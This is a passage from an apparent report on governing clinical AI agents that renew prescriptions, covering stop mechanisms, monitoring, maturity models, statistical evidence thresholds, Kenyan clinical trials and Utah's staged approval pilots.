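| Monitoring with alarms | Plant a run of errors in a test copy and time the alarm | The alarm goes to a mailbox that nobody reads at weekends |
| Authority to stop the agent at any hour | Ask the night supervisor to stop it at 3 a.m. on a Sunday | Only the vendor can stop it, and its office opens on Monday |
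| Incident reporting | Follow a pharmacist's complaint to the people who review the agent | The pharmacy corrected the order and told nobody |
| Staff to take over | Process a day's renewals without the agent | The clinic has reassigned the nurse who used to do them |

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a handbook chapter for academic medical centres, recommends that a log record which agent acted, for which patient, what information it used, when, and what action resulted. The hospital should also log the software version and the age of each result. An agent that last synchronised with the patient record several hours ago can give an order that is sensible for the data it has but not for the patient's current condition. An investigator would not see why without knowing the age of the data.

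Vendors often ask for broad access to the patient record because it makes installation easier. The chapter suggests that hospitals negotiate this access down to the minimum the agent needs and enforce the limit through the record system's own authorisation controls.

To set up a stop mechanism, the hospital must decide four things in advance: what makes the agent pause automatically, who may pause and restart it by hand, how staff do the work while it is paused, and how often to test these arrangements. In the chapter's example, an agent that sorts messages pauses when an unusual share of them goes to an unexpected destination. The renewal agent could have a similar trigger. It escalated 28% of requests in its first five months, so if it escalated only 10% in a week, the hospital would have reason to pause it and investigate, even if no patient had complained.

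Rehearsing a pause of the agent can reveal problems that reading the plan would not. The pause might stop the agent but not the scheduling program that acts on its output, or the fallback might rely on a role that nobody covers at night. The staff who would be on duty should carry out the rehearsal, because a test led by the project team on a weekday afternoon shows little about how the plan would work on a Sunday night.

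Monitoring has to catch slow decline as well as sudden faults. Yang and colleagues explain that incident reports work poorly for this because a system can gradually become less accurate without producing any event that someone would report. They recommend minimum standards for how a hospital detects such changes, how often it reports them, whether it examines results separately for different patient groups, and what it does when results worsen.

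The abilities depend on one another. A good alarm is useless if the person who hears it isn't allowed to stop the agent, and stopping the agent may harm patients if nobody can do its work. Telukunta and colleagues account for this by giving the weakest part the most weight when they score governance, where other schemes take an average. A hospital that is strong in six abilities but has nobody who can stop the agent at night should count as unprepared for Level 3.

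### The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems and technology companies, released joint guidance in September 2025 (HIT Consultant, 2025). The guidance has seven elements: policies and governance structures, privacy and transparency, data security, ongoing quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training.

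*New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026), a viewpoint in *JAMA*, sets out what some of these involve. To assess risk and bias, a hospital asks the vendor for its bias data and a model card, a short document on how the model was built and tested. The hospital then tests the tool on local data and audits it regularly for bias. Clinicians receive training for their role and guidance on each tool.

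The Coalition followed the guidance with playbooks on how to carry it out. More than 150 people from over 100 organisations worked on them, according to HIT Consultant. The playbooks correspond to a voluntary certification that the Joint Commission is developing. The Joint Commission's accreditation surveys already matter greatly to hospitals, so insurers and boards could come to expect the certification.

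The guidance is a sensible base for any hospital and covers monitoring and incident reporting. But it addresses all kinds of health AI, most of which cannot place orders. A hospital that uses an agent also needs to be able to control the agent's logins, reconstruct its sequences of actions and stop work in progress.

### A maturity model for fleets of agents

*Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, January 2026, revised in May) addresses those missing parts. It proposes a four-level maturity model, which is a scale for how well an organisation does something. These levels are unrelated to the authorisation levels in this report.

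- At the ad hoc level, single-purpose agents such as a question-answering chatbot run in isolation, with little central control.
- At the managed level, the hospital gives every agent a managed identity, controls access centrally and keeps logs.
- At the integrated level, agents share information with one another under common rules.
- At the optimised level, a central program sets priorities, coordinates the agents and resolves conflicts between them, under human oversight.

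Seven measurements determine the level, and a hospital must meet all seven thresholds to reach it.

| Measurement | Ad hoc | Managed | Integrated | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | Under 50% | At least 80% | At least 95% | At least 99% |
| Median time to cancel a retired agent's login | Over 30 days | 14 days or less | 7 days or less | 48 hours or less |
| Logged uses of tools | Under 25% | At least 60% | At least 85% | At least 95% |
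| Agents running with no active owner or approval | Over 20% | 10% or less | 5% or less | 2% or less |
| Workflows limited to the patient data they need | Under 40% | At least 60% | At least 80% | At least 95% |
| Agents that have drifted from their approved configuration | Over 30% | 15% or less | 8% or less | 3% or less |
| Incidents per agent per month | Over 0.15 | 0.10 or less | 0.05 or less | 0.02 or less |

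A hospital can count most of these things, which is an advantage over asking managers whether their governance is good. But a hospital where 65% of agents have owners falls between the first two levels. The upper levels are also described in terms of many connected agents, so a hospital that sensibly keeps three agents separate does not fit them, however well it controls each one.

The larger omission is clinical, since none of the seven measurements shows how often the agent's orders are wrong, how soon anyone notices, or whether staff can take over. The incident rate comes closest, but a hospital can lower it by failing to look for incidents. The "managed" threshold for logging would also let up to 40% of an agent's tool uses go unrecorded, which is unacceptable for software that sends prescriptions.

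Prakash and colleagues had no field data, so they tested the model by simulation. They invented three hospitals with 150, 400 and 800 beds, which started with 4, 10 and 22 agents respectively. They ran each hospital 1,000 times for six simulated months under four kinds of governance: none, a simple register of agents, general risk management, and the full framework they propose. The full framework cut incidents by 56–63% compared with no governance. Only hospitals using it reached the managed level, and they did so in just 18–21% of runs.

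The size of the reduction largely follows from the simulation's assumptions that the full framework would detect 78–92% of problems and that general risk management would detect 25–50%. The paper labels its results as model projections and describes most of the thresholds as expert judgement or assumption.

After six months under the full framework, the medium-sized hospital's average results met six of the seven thresholds for the managed level. They missed the seventh, with 0.12 incidents per agent per month against a limit of 0.10. So even in a simulation that favours the framework, a hospital can have owners and logs, cancel logins quickly, and still have too many incidents.

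### Does better governance justify looser approval?

The argument for looser approval is that a well-governed hospital finds and repairs mistakes quickly, so it can let the agent act before staff review the case. In the simple model used earlier, such a hospital has a higher r, the share of an error's harm that staff can still prevent when they review a case afterwards.

This example uses the same invented figures as before, including 0.5 units of harm from waiting. One clinic telephones patients the same morning and prevents 80% of the harm from the errors its reviewers find. Another clinic reaches fewer patients and prevents 40%. Review after action results in 1.04 units of harm per case in the first clinic and 1.52 in the second, while prior approval results in 1.30 in both. Level 3 is therefore better for the first clinic and Level 2 for the second, although they use identical software.

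Governance also limits how long a fault lasts. Suppose the agent processes 200 renewals a day, including weekends, and a faulty update on Friday morning makes 20 of them wrong each day. A nurse notices that evening. If the nurse can stop the agent, the fault affects 20 patients. If only a manager can stop the agent, and the manager is away until Monday morning, the fault affects 60.

The claim is partly right, but good governance improves prior approval too. A hospital that organises its reviewers well can answer requests within minutes, so waiting does less harm. If that harm falls from 0.5 to 0.1 units in the better clinic, the total loss under prior approval is only 0.90 units per case, and Level 2 is again better. A well-run hospital may therefore have less need for a looser level than a badly run one where approval takes three days.

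Governance cannot make an irreversible action reversible or a poor agent accurate. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* accepts reviewing an agent's actions afterwards only where staff can easily reverse them, the volume is too high to check each case, and the hospital reliably detects anomalies before they do harm. Only the last condition depends on governance. The chapter suggests controls that require approval of every clinical order, however well governed the institution is, but it invites hospitals to adjust them.

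Poor governance is therefore a sound reason to refuse Level 3 or above. Even with good governance, the hospital still needs evidence about the agent and a setting where later review can prevent most of the harm before it grants those levels. Direct evidence from hospitals would help, but Prakash and colleagues could find no deployment data for their own framework, and a simulation that assumes governance works cannot test that assumption.

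### Paper policies and unreliable ratings

A hospital can write an excellent policy and not follow it. Telukunta and colleagues make this objection to maturity models in general, most of which measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them. Yang and colleagues add that demands for more documents can become a burden. The simulation gives some idea of the effect of incomplete governance. When adoption of the full framework stalled part-way, the incident rate was 0.186 per agent per month, compared with 0.111 when adoption continued, and the hospital lost about 80% of the benefit.

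An assessment of governance should test what staff can do and put much less weight on written policies. A hospital that stops its agent at 3 a.m. and processes the next day's renewals by hand learns whether its staff can manage without the agent, which a policy review can't show. Drills take time and disrupt work, so a hospital might rehearse twice a year for an agent at Level 3 and more often at Level 4.

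The reliability of the ratings is harder to fix. A hospital that assesses itself has reasons to be generous, especially if a higher score lets it save clinicians' time. Outside assessors may disagree with one another, and few developers of maturity models have checked whether they do. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the maturity, readiness and governance models for AI agents in October 2026 and found none that reported how well assessors agreed on its levels.

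They then measured agreement for their own model, which assigns a released version of an agent one of eight levels. The level depends on 40 features, such as whether a run can continue without limit and whether actions with real consequences wait for a person's approval. Panels of three AI judges read selected files from 30 publicly available agents and rated each feature, and fixed rules converted the ratings into a level.

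When a new panel judged the same files, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. In another comparison, of 22 agents, the panel changed and so did the selection of files for most agents. Only 11 of the 22 levels stayed the same, which was no better than chance after adjusting for how common each level was. The two panels still tended to agree on individual features that both had rated. The levels changed largely because one panel had seen the file that settled a crucial point and the other had not.

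The same problem left 12 of the 30 agents without a definite level. Whenever the judges could not rate a crucial feature, the material they needed existed but was not among the files they saw. Agreement was also poor on two of the features that matter most for safety, whether an agent reports its failures and whether it keeps outside text separate from its instructions.

These results come from software rather than hospitals, and from AI judges of a single model family, run by the scale's developers. Naik and colleagues do not claim that their levels predict safety, and they warn against using them to accept an agent for deployment. But an assessor who visits a hospital also sees a selection of documents, usually chosen by the hospital. If the choice of evidence can change half of the levels in a fairly mechanical exercise, it could easily change a hospital's level.

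Ratings in the study were fairly stable when the evidence was fixed, which suggests that a certifying body should specify exactly what evidence every hospital must show. It might ask for the logs of 20 actions that the assessor picks at random, a recording of the most recent stop drill, and the full list of software accounts. It should also report missing evidence as missing, as Naik and colleagues do, instead of counting it as a pass or a fail.

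Telukunta and colleagues scored 35 organisations' AI deployments from public sources and placed all 35 in the lowest band of their scale. Companies seldom publish their internal controls, so the low scores may reflect limited disclosure as much as weak governance.

Outside evaluators have less reason to be generous than a hospital assessing itself. Besides the planned Joint Commission certificate, the accreditation body URAC offers a programme for health-care AI. HIT Consultant (2025) describes the programme in promotional terms, and its claim that the standards are measurable does not show that accredited hospitals have fewer incidents. Accreditors also generally earn fees from the organisations they assess. A public body could avoid part of this conflict of interest by choosing and paying the evaluator itself. Utah has a network of evaluators for its own pilots.

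### Small hospitals

Strict governance requirements could prevent small hospitals from using the looser authorisation levels, even though these hospitals may be the ones with too few clinicians to approve each case. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) recommends that compliance, medical, technology and nursing leaders all review a policy before the hospital adopts it. A university hospital has a department behind each of these roles, but in a 20-bed hospital one person may hold two of them and also work shifts.

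Percentage thresholds also disadvantage hospitals with few agents in a less obvious way. In the maturity model of Prakash and colleagues, a hospital with four agents can reach the managed level only if all four have owners, because three out of four is 75%. A hospital with 22 agents can leave two without an owner and still meet both ownership thresholds. The incident threshold for the top level has the same effect. One incident in a year puts the hospital with four agents just over the limit, at 0.021 per agent per month, while the hospital with 22 can have five and stay within it.

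Lowering standards for small hospitals would be a poor answer, because their patients would then bear more risk from the same software. Thresholds that allow for small numbers would remove the arithmetic problem. It would also help to separate the abilities a hospital must have on site from those it can share.

Hospitals can share monitoring, log analysis and security checks. Covering every hour of the week takes at least four full-time posts, and more with holidays and sickness, which is far more than a hospital with four agents can justify. If ten hospitals pooled the work, each would pay for about half a post. The shared team would also see ten times as many cases as a team at one hospital, so it would detect a rare fault sooner. Hospitals can also use templates such as the one from Kansas instead of each writing their own policy, and the Coalition for Health AI intends its playbooks to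 work in clinics with few resources.

Ensuring that someone can stop the agent at any hour need not be expensive. Finding out why an agent has gone wrong takes a specialist, but anyone on duty who knows how and has permission can pause it. Most hospitals already have a senior nurse on duty at night who could do this, provided that nobody penalises the nurse for a false alarm.

Even with a shared team, each hospital needs its own owner for the agent, a check that the agent works on its own patients, and staff who can do the work while the agent is off. The shared team can see that renewals have doubled but cannot visit a patient who has not answered the telephone. Bergman cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used warning system for severe infection, to show that a vendor's good results do not guarantee good results locally. An outage at the shared service would also leave all ten hospitals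 unmonitored at once, so their agents should fall back to Level 2 whenever the connection fails.

A small hospital that cannot maintain these local abilities can still use agents at Levels 1 and 2, with approval by a remote clinician if it has too few of its own. This costs more per case than Level 3 and saves less staff time, so part of the unfairness remains. Public funding for shared monitoring and remote approval would reduce it without weakening protection for small hospitals' patients.

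## What evidence shows that a system is mature

A hospital needs to know how often its agent is wrong, even if it can stop the agent at any hour. Maturity applies to one version performing one action in one setting, so a product's age, reputation and customer list are poor evidence of it. For example, if earlier versions of a renewal agent have handled a million requests in general practice, a newly released version still has no record there, and no version has a record in a kidney clinic.

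Published research gives hospitals limited help in judging whether a system is mature. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of how to validate agents, notes that earlier surveys sort the field by what agents can do rather than by what developers must show before and during use.

### Six stages of testing

| Stage | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Whether the agent can do a task with known answers, including rare and dangerous cases | How it copes with real patients and records |
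| Past records | What it would have decided in thousands of real local cases | What would have happened if staff had followed it |
| Silent running | How it performs on live data, compared with doctors who cannot see its answers | How clinicians and patients respond to it |
| Supervised use | How often clinicians change its work, and how long that takes | How safe it would be without them |
| Controlled trials | Whether patients do better than with usual care | Rare harms, or the effects of a different version |
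| Long-term monitoring | Rare harms and gradual decline | Whether the agent caused a change, unless there is a comparison group |

Zhu and colleagues sort benchmarks into three tiers. The simplest tests one skill on clean inputs, for example with a question about lisinopril's effect on potassium. The middle tier requires several steps, such as finding the last potassium result in a mock record before deciding. In the most demanding tier, the agent completes a whole workflow inside a real or simulated record system.

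Benchmarks are the safest way to test an agent on dangerous cases, because a tester can invent 500 patients with a potassium level of 6.2 without putting anyone at risk. But the model may have seen the questions during training, and Fan and colleagues warn that a correct final answer can conceal an invalid process. For example, an agent that renews lisinopril after reading another patient's potassium result may be right by luck. Testers should check which records the agent opened, and should make some of its tools fail on purpose to see whether it detects the fault.

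A hospital can use past records to test an agent on thousands of local cases overnight, but the doctors' decisions at the time influenced the outcomes. If a doctor refused to renew a prescription, nobody knows whether the drug would have harmed that patient. The agent also can't ask the patients in these records follow-up questions.

Another hospital's records are weaker evidence still. Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, cite analyses of AI in radiology in which fewer than 6% of models kept their original performance on outside data. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) proposes calibrating an agent on the hospital's own past cases and letting it skip review only where a statistical lower bound on its performance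 is high enough. Otherwise the agent must give consistent answers over five runs, or clinicians take every case. The paper warns that one hospital's thresholds do not carry over to another, and that certification on past cases cannot replace monitoring after launch.

Silent running adds live data, including late laboratory results and half-finished notes. It suits an agent that only reads records. An agent that questions patients can't be completely silent, so the hospital would have to allow the conversation but hide the agent's decision. Someone must also be ready to respond if a patient mentions chest pain.

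When clinicians supervise an agent, good results reflect their work as well as the agent's. If 2 patients in 1,000 come to harm, the hospital cannot tell how many others the doctors protected unless it records every change they made and why. A controlled trial tests whether patients do better with the system than without it. Long-term monitoring then follows far more patients than a trial can. *Beyond Component Testing* notes that European Union law already requires makers of medical devices to monitor their products after sale.

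The name of a study design can suggest a later stage than the study reached. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* describes a prospective study of prescribing errors, but its 91 errors came from 40 written cases, not from patients receiving care. A pharmacist working with the software reached 61% accuracy. This result is useful as a benchmark, but it does not show how many errors the pair would catch on a ward.

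Fan and colleagues rate the maturity of testing on a five-level scale: static benchmarks, interactive agent benchmarks, past patient data, external evaluation, and prospective work in real clinical settings. They place only selected systems on the scale and don't count how many of their 557 studies reached each level, but their list of 31 representative systems and components gives a fair impression. For all 31, the main test was a benchmark, a simulation, past data, expert assessment or laboratory work, never a study of patients receiving care. The top level combines silent running with clinical trials, which a hospital should keep apart because a silent agent has not yet affected anyone.

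Wider research on language models in health care has the same weakness. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 review of 519 studies, of which only 5% used data from real patient care. Nearly all the studies measured accuracy, but only 1.2% examined whether a model's confidence matched its performance, which an agent's escalation decisions often depend on.

### Studies in real clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the strongest live studies of a language-model system, a randomised trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care, used an electronic record with or without a tool called AI Consult. The tool ran on GPT-4o, analysed the officer's notes during the visit, and showed a green, yellow or red signal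 with advice. The officers made every decision, which puts the tool at Level 1.

The investigators randomised 103 officers instead of individual patients, because an officer who had seen the tool's advice for one patient might apply it to the next. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and telephoned them on days 3 and 14. Treatment counted as a failure if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed emergency or higher-level care, or had a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

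After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw figures had shown more failures with AI, and the trial showed no clear benefit to patients. However, in a review of 2,000 visits, experts more often found an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the notes of officers who had the tool.

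Agweyu and colleagues call the assistance safe, and reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, to the tool. But the investigators designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, and acknowledge that it was too small to rule out rare severe harm. Later simulations suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The clinics also belonged to one private network with regular audits and peer review, so results could differ in clinics without those checks.

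During the trial, a minor configuration error gave some officers in the control group access to the tool until staff corrected it. If the tool had been an agent able to prescribe, the same error could have let it act where nobody had authorised it.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports an audit of a language-model system in 16 Kenyan primary care clinics in 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, more than half, the clinician did not catch the harmful recommendation and it ended up in the final notes. In 118 cases, the tool's advice fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first draft. The tool therefore removed risks in more cases than it added them, but these counts don't show whether the risks it removed were as serious as the ones it added.

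*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial of AMIE, a Google system related to the g-AMIE software described earlier. General cardiologists in this trial also found errors, reporting clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, although they often called them mild. They usually spotted these, and a cardiologist working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The paper calls autonomous use premature and notes that the trial did not test it.

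All three studies evaluated advice, and they support Level 1 with an attentive clinician. None of the systems placed an order, so the studies provide no error rate for orders. Utah's prescribing pilots are a closer test of ordering.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose a renewal agent handles 250 cases and reviewers find no serious error. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the agent errs in a share p of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of getting through n of them without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

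(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 250 clean cases the bound is 3/250, or 1.2%. A clinic that processes 200 renewals a day could therefore send out two or more seriously wrong prescriptions daily with an agent that made no such errors in its pilot.

| Cases reviewed | Upper bound with no errors | Upper bound with one error | Chance that a 1-in-1,000 harm appears at least once |
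|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 4.7% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1.9% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.47% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% | 95% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.016% | Almost 100% |

The last column shows how easily a pilot can miss a rare harm. A harm that occurs once in 1,000 cases has a 78% chance of not appearing in a 250-case pilot. To show that the rate of serious harm is no higher than 1 in 10,000, a hospital needs about 30,000 cases with no serious harm. That takes 150 days at 200 renewals a day, and 1,000 hours of clinicians' time at two minutes per case.

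These numbers are optimistic because the formula assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 60%, the bound for 250 clean cases rises from 1.2% to 2%, and the 1-in-10,000 target needs 50,000 cases. A hospital that has measured its catch rate can correct for it.

Patients of the same doctor also have similar illnesses and notes, so 250 of them contain less information than 250 independent cases. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by planning for one and a half times as many patients as a simple calculation required. With the same allowance, 250 cases count as about 167, and the upper bound rises to 1.8%. Their study found no serious event attributed to the tool among 4,693 patients, which gives an upper bound of roughly 1 in 1,000 by the same calculation. This is reassuring about advice to clinical officers, provided the reviewers attributed the events correctly,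 but the bound is still ten times higher than 1 in 10,000.

A developer can also make the rule unreliable by repeating the test until the agent passes. An agent that errs in 1.5% of cases has about a 2% chance of completing 250 cases without an error. If the developer may restart the count after each failure, the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is 21%, even if the agent has not improved. The hospital should set the number of cases before the test begins and count every attempt.

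The same caution applies to success rates. Suppose the agent makes the right decision in 245 of 250 cases, or 98%. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* uses the one-sided 95% Wilson lower bound, which is about 96% in this example. A hospital that requires 97% should not promote the agent yet, even though the observed rate is higher.

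Few hospitals can collect 30,000 cases for each action, but hospitals that run the same version in similar clinics could pool their results. They could also count a more common mistake that usually comes before the harm. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 1 in 100 renewals issued without a recent potassium result leads to serious harm, and that serious harm arises in no other way. If 300 cases include no such renewal, the upper limit is 1% for the rate of the mistake and 1 in 10,000 for the rate of harm. The assumption that serious harm arises in no other way is the weak one, because the method protects only against routes to harm that someone has thought of.

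### Agreement with a clinician

Pilot programmes tend to report an agreement rate, the share of the agent's decisions that a reviewing clinician would also have made. This is easy to collect because a clinician is reviewing the cases anyway. But an agent can have a high agreement rate and still make bad decisions. If doctors approve 97% of renewal requests, a program that approves every request will agree with them 97% of the time, even though it approves all the requests they would have refused.

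When an agent is judged by how often it agrees with clinicians, mistakes they share count as successes. For example, an agent that gave the same unexplained potassium doses as the Jordanian intensive care doctors would have agreed with them perfectly.

An agent's rate of agreement with clinicians can also understate its accuracy. In an invented example from Amoei and colleagues, the model is right in 92.5% of cases but agrees with the clinician in only 86%, if each decision is a yes or no. A hospital that sent only the disagreements to an expert would miss the 15 cases per 1,000 in which both are wrong.

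In the Kenyan trial, officers often did not fully follow advice that an expert panel considered sound. The panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red signal, meaning the tool had flagged something in the officer's notes as wrong or harmful. It rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and partly in 57%, and the panel thought their response was justified in 28%. Agreement was bound to be low because the tool and the officer already differed in these cases, but using it to grade the tool would have led to the wrong conclusion.

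Agreement with a guideline is also limited evidence of maturity, because advice can follow the guideline for the diagnosis and still include a drug that is dangerous for the patient. In the 2024 audit, management advice matched local guidelines in 1,455 of the 1,469 records, but 115 records contained harmful advice. At least 101 records must therefore have contained harmful advice even though their management advice matched the guidelines.

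Better evidence comes from patient outcomes and from experts who judge cases without knowing which decision was the agent's. The experts should review every disagreement and a random sample of the agreements, because errors shared by the agent and the clinician can appear only among the agreements.

### Weak groups behind a good average

An average can hide poor performance in a small group. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 renewals, 900 for patients with healthy kidneys and 100 for patients with kidney disease. If it is right in 99% of the first group and 80% of the second, its overall score is 97.1%, even though it gets one in five decisions wrong for the patients for whom a wrong renewal is most dangerous.

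A pilot also shows less about small groups of patients. A 250-case pilot in the same clinic would include about 25 patients with kidney disease. If the pilot found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2% overall but about 11% for patients with kidney disease.

Large trials have the same problem. Only 136 of the 9,347 patients in the main Kenyan analysis were over 55, and 64 of those were in the AI group. Even if none of the 64 had come to harm, the harm rate for older patients could have been nearly 5%. A care home could therefore learn very little from this trial.

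A hospital should therefore name the patient groups that matter before testing begins and recruit enough patients from each. For renewals, these might include people with kidney disease, people over 80, and those who answer the agent's questions in a second language. Fan and colleagues add race and sex, because language models have repeated false beliefs about race and shown bias in written clinical cases. The list has to be limited, since 20 groups with 250 cases each require 5,000 cases. Where a group is too small to test, the simplest option is to leave it out of the authorisation and send those patients to a clinician.

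### Treating an agent like a trainee doctor

Supervisors of medical residents face a similar problem, because a resident becomes competent at some tasks sooner than others and the supervisor has to decide when to stop checking each one. Many training programmes use entrustable professional activities, which the education researcher Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. Each activity is a unit of clinical work, such as prescribing routine drugs or handing over a patient at the end of a shift, that a supervisor can entrust to a trainee who has shown they can do it.

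For each activity, the trainee typically moves through five steps:

1. watching someone else do it;
2. doing it with a supervisor in the room;
3. doing it with a supervisor nearby, who checks afterwards;
4. doing it without supervision;
5. supervising others.

A resident may be at the fourth step for taking blood samples and the second for lumbar punctures. Supervisors choose the step using evidence such as direct observation, discussion of cases and colleagues' reports. They also consider whether the resident is honest about mistakes and asks for help when unsure.

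The method suits agents in several ways. It grants independence by task, as authorisation levels do, and requires evidence from real work as well as examinations. Its first four steps roughly match silent running, approval before action, review after action and sampled review. Asking for help corresponds to escalation, which a hospital can test by removing a necessary laboratory result and seeing whether the agent stops. This test is worth doing because language models in one benchmark that Fan and colleagues describe gave answers even when the information was incomplete.

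Safavi-Naini and colleagues, drawing on the same tradition, describe an AI system's competence by the patient's condition, the phase of care, the setting, the clinician's role and the task, together with three features of how the system takes part in human decisions, including its authority. These can combine into billions of distinct situations, and they argue that testing in one provides very little evidence about another.

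A short run of successful cases is weaker evidence of maturity for an agent than for a trainee. A resident who can manage low potassium safely can probably learn to manage low sodium quickly, because both draw on years of training in how the body works. Supervisors rely on that training when they entrust an activity to a resident after watching it perhaps 20 times. If an agent handles 20 cases without error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14% (the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound), and the supervisor has much less reason to trust its general ability. A model may handle potassium well but fail on sodium because the laboratory reports it under an unfamiliar name.

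Safavi-Naini and colleagues probably overstate the point, however. They derive their claim from the structure of their framework and do not measure how well performance in one situation predicts performance in another. Renewing lisinopril and renewing ramipril, a closely related drug, in the same clinic involve the same record, the same blood tests and nearly the same rules, so evidence about the first should be some evidence about the second. Otherwise, nobody could test an agent in enough situations to use it. A sensible compromise is to group actions that share data, rules and likely harms, and to run a shorter test before adding a new action to a group.

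A larger difference between residents and agents is scale. A resident's bad habit harms some of that resident's patients, and colleagues with different habits may notice it, whereas an agent repeats its flaw wherever the same version runs. If 50 clinics each process 200 renewals a day, an error that occurs once in 10,000 cases happens about once a day. An error rate that a supervisor might accept in one resident can therefore be too high for an agent, and a hospital that promotes an agent should initially cap its daily caseload.

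Copying also makes evidence easier to gather, because fifty clinics that run the same version can combine their results and reach 30,000 cases in three days. No resident will ever perform one task that often under observation. Testers can also give the agent 1,000 slight variations of the same difficult case, which would be impractical with a trainee. Supervisors need this extra evidence because they cannot assume that an agent has the shared medical training that lets them trust a resident after 20 cases.

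## Utah's staged approvals for AI prescribing

Utah's contracts with companies whose software renews prescriptions or starts treatment set thresholds for reducing physician review. Physicians approve every case at first, then check every case afterwards, and finally check only a sample. To reach the next stage, a company must handle a set number of cases and, in at least two of the pilots, its software must match physicians' decisions at a stated rate.

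### Regulatory mitigation agreements

The Utah Legislature defines a regulatory mitigation agreement as one that lets a company use AI "despite a law or rule that might impede or interfere with that use". The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates these agreements, but the agency that regulates the field must also sign. For prescribing, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ), an agreement changes how a rule applies to one company for a limited time and leaves the rule itself in place.

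According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*, a company must first show that it has the technical skill and money to run the test, and a workable plan to monitor and reduce the risks. The likely benefits to consumers must outweigh the risks, and the size and length of the test must match those risks. The agreement must then specify who may use the product and where, the safeguards, the rule being adjusted, and what the company tells users and reports to the state. The first term lasts at most 12 months. The office can extend it twice, by 12 months each time, or end it at any point.

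In its agreement with Doctronic, Utah promised not to take action for "unlawful conduct" when the software authorises a renewal within the agreed terms. A human physician remains the named prescriber on every order. The state also promised not to enforce its rules on unprofessional conduct against that physician merely for being named on the order, provided the physician has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. This is hard to reconcile with the statement in the office's FAQ that the licensing standards for the responsible professionals "are untouched".

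Patients keep their right to sue. But once physicians stop approving each renewal in advance, the named prescriber may never have seen it and has some protection from discipline for relying on the software. The name on the prescription is then a weaker safeguard than it looks, because the prescriber had no chance to refuse the renewal.

### The five pilots

Doctronic, Legion Health and August AI renew existing prescriptions. Nolla Health and Expect Fitness run what the state calls care pathway pilots, in which software assesses a patient and recommends treatment for a narrow set of conditions.

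| Pilot | Permitted actions | Main exclusions | Approved beforehand | Agreement required | Reviewed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days | Controlled drugs, injectables, new prescriptions, dose changes | First 250 patients, later changed to 250 prescriptions per medication group | Measured, but the agreement sets no figure | Next 1,000 patients, then 5–10% of renewals monthly |
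| Legion | Renew maintenance psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants | Controlled drugs, benzodiazepines, antipsychotics, new prescriptions, dose changes | First 250 requests | Above 98%, then above 99% | Next 1,000 requests, then random monthly samples |
| Nolla | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe treatments applied to the skin | Under-18s, severe acne, pregnancy, breastfeeding, all oral drugs | First 100 patients, with two physicians each | At least 95%, with no missed hard stops | Up to 500 patients, then at least 10% monthly |
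| August AI | Renew existing prescriptions | Controlled drugs, new prescriptions, dose changes | Every renewal in the first phase | No figure in the FAQ | No figure in the FAQ |
| Expect Fitness | Assess patients, screen symptoms, recommend conservative physical therapy exercises | Anything outside that scope | No figure in the FAQ | No figure in the FAQ | No figure in the FAQ |

A hard stop is a condition that forces the software to hand the case to a human. The hard stops listed in the Utah Department of Commerce's summary of the Legion agreement are suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania, pregnancy, and a patient's request for a human.

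The prescribing pilots start at Level 2 of the working scale (approval before action), move to Level 3 (review after action) and finish at Level 4 (sampled review). None of the published plans reaches Level 5, where nobody routinely reads cases.

Level 3 also requires a deadline for the review. Physicians must review Nolla's cases weekly in its second stage. Doctronic's agreement requires "retrospective review" of every renewal in Phase 2 without saying how soon, although the Utah Department of Commerce told the state's medical board that it would happen soon after the prescription is issued. Under weekly review, a patient could use the wrong medicine for a week before a physician checks the case. That is usually a minor problem for an acne cream but could be serious for a blood thinner.

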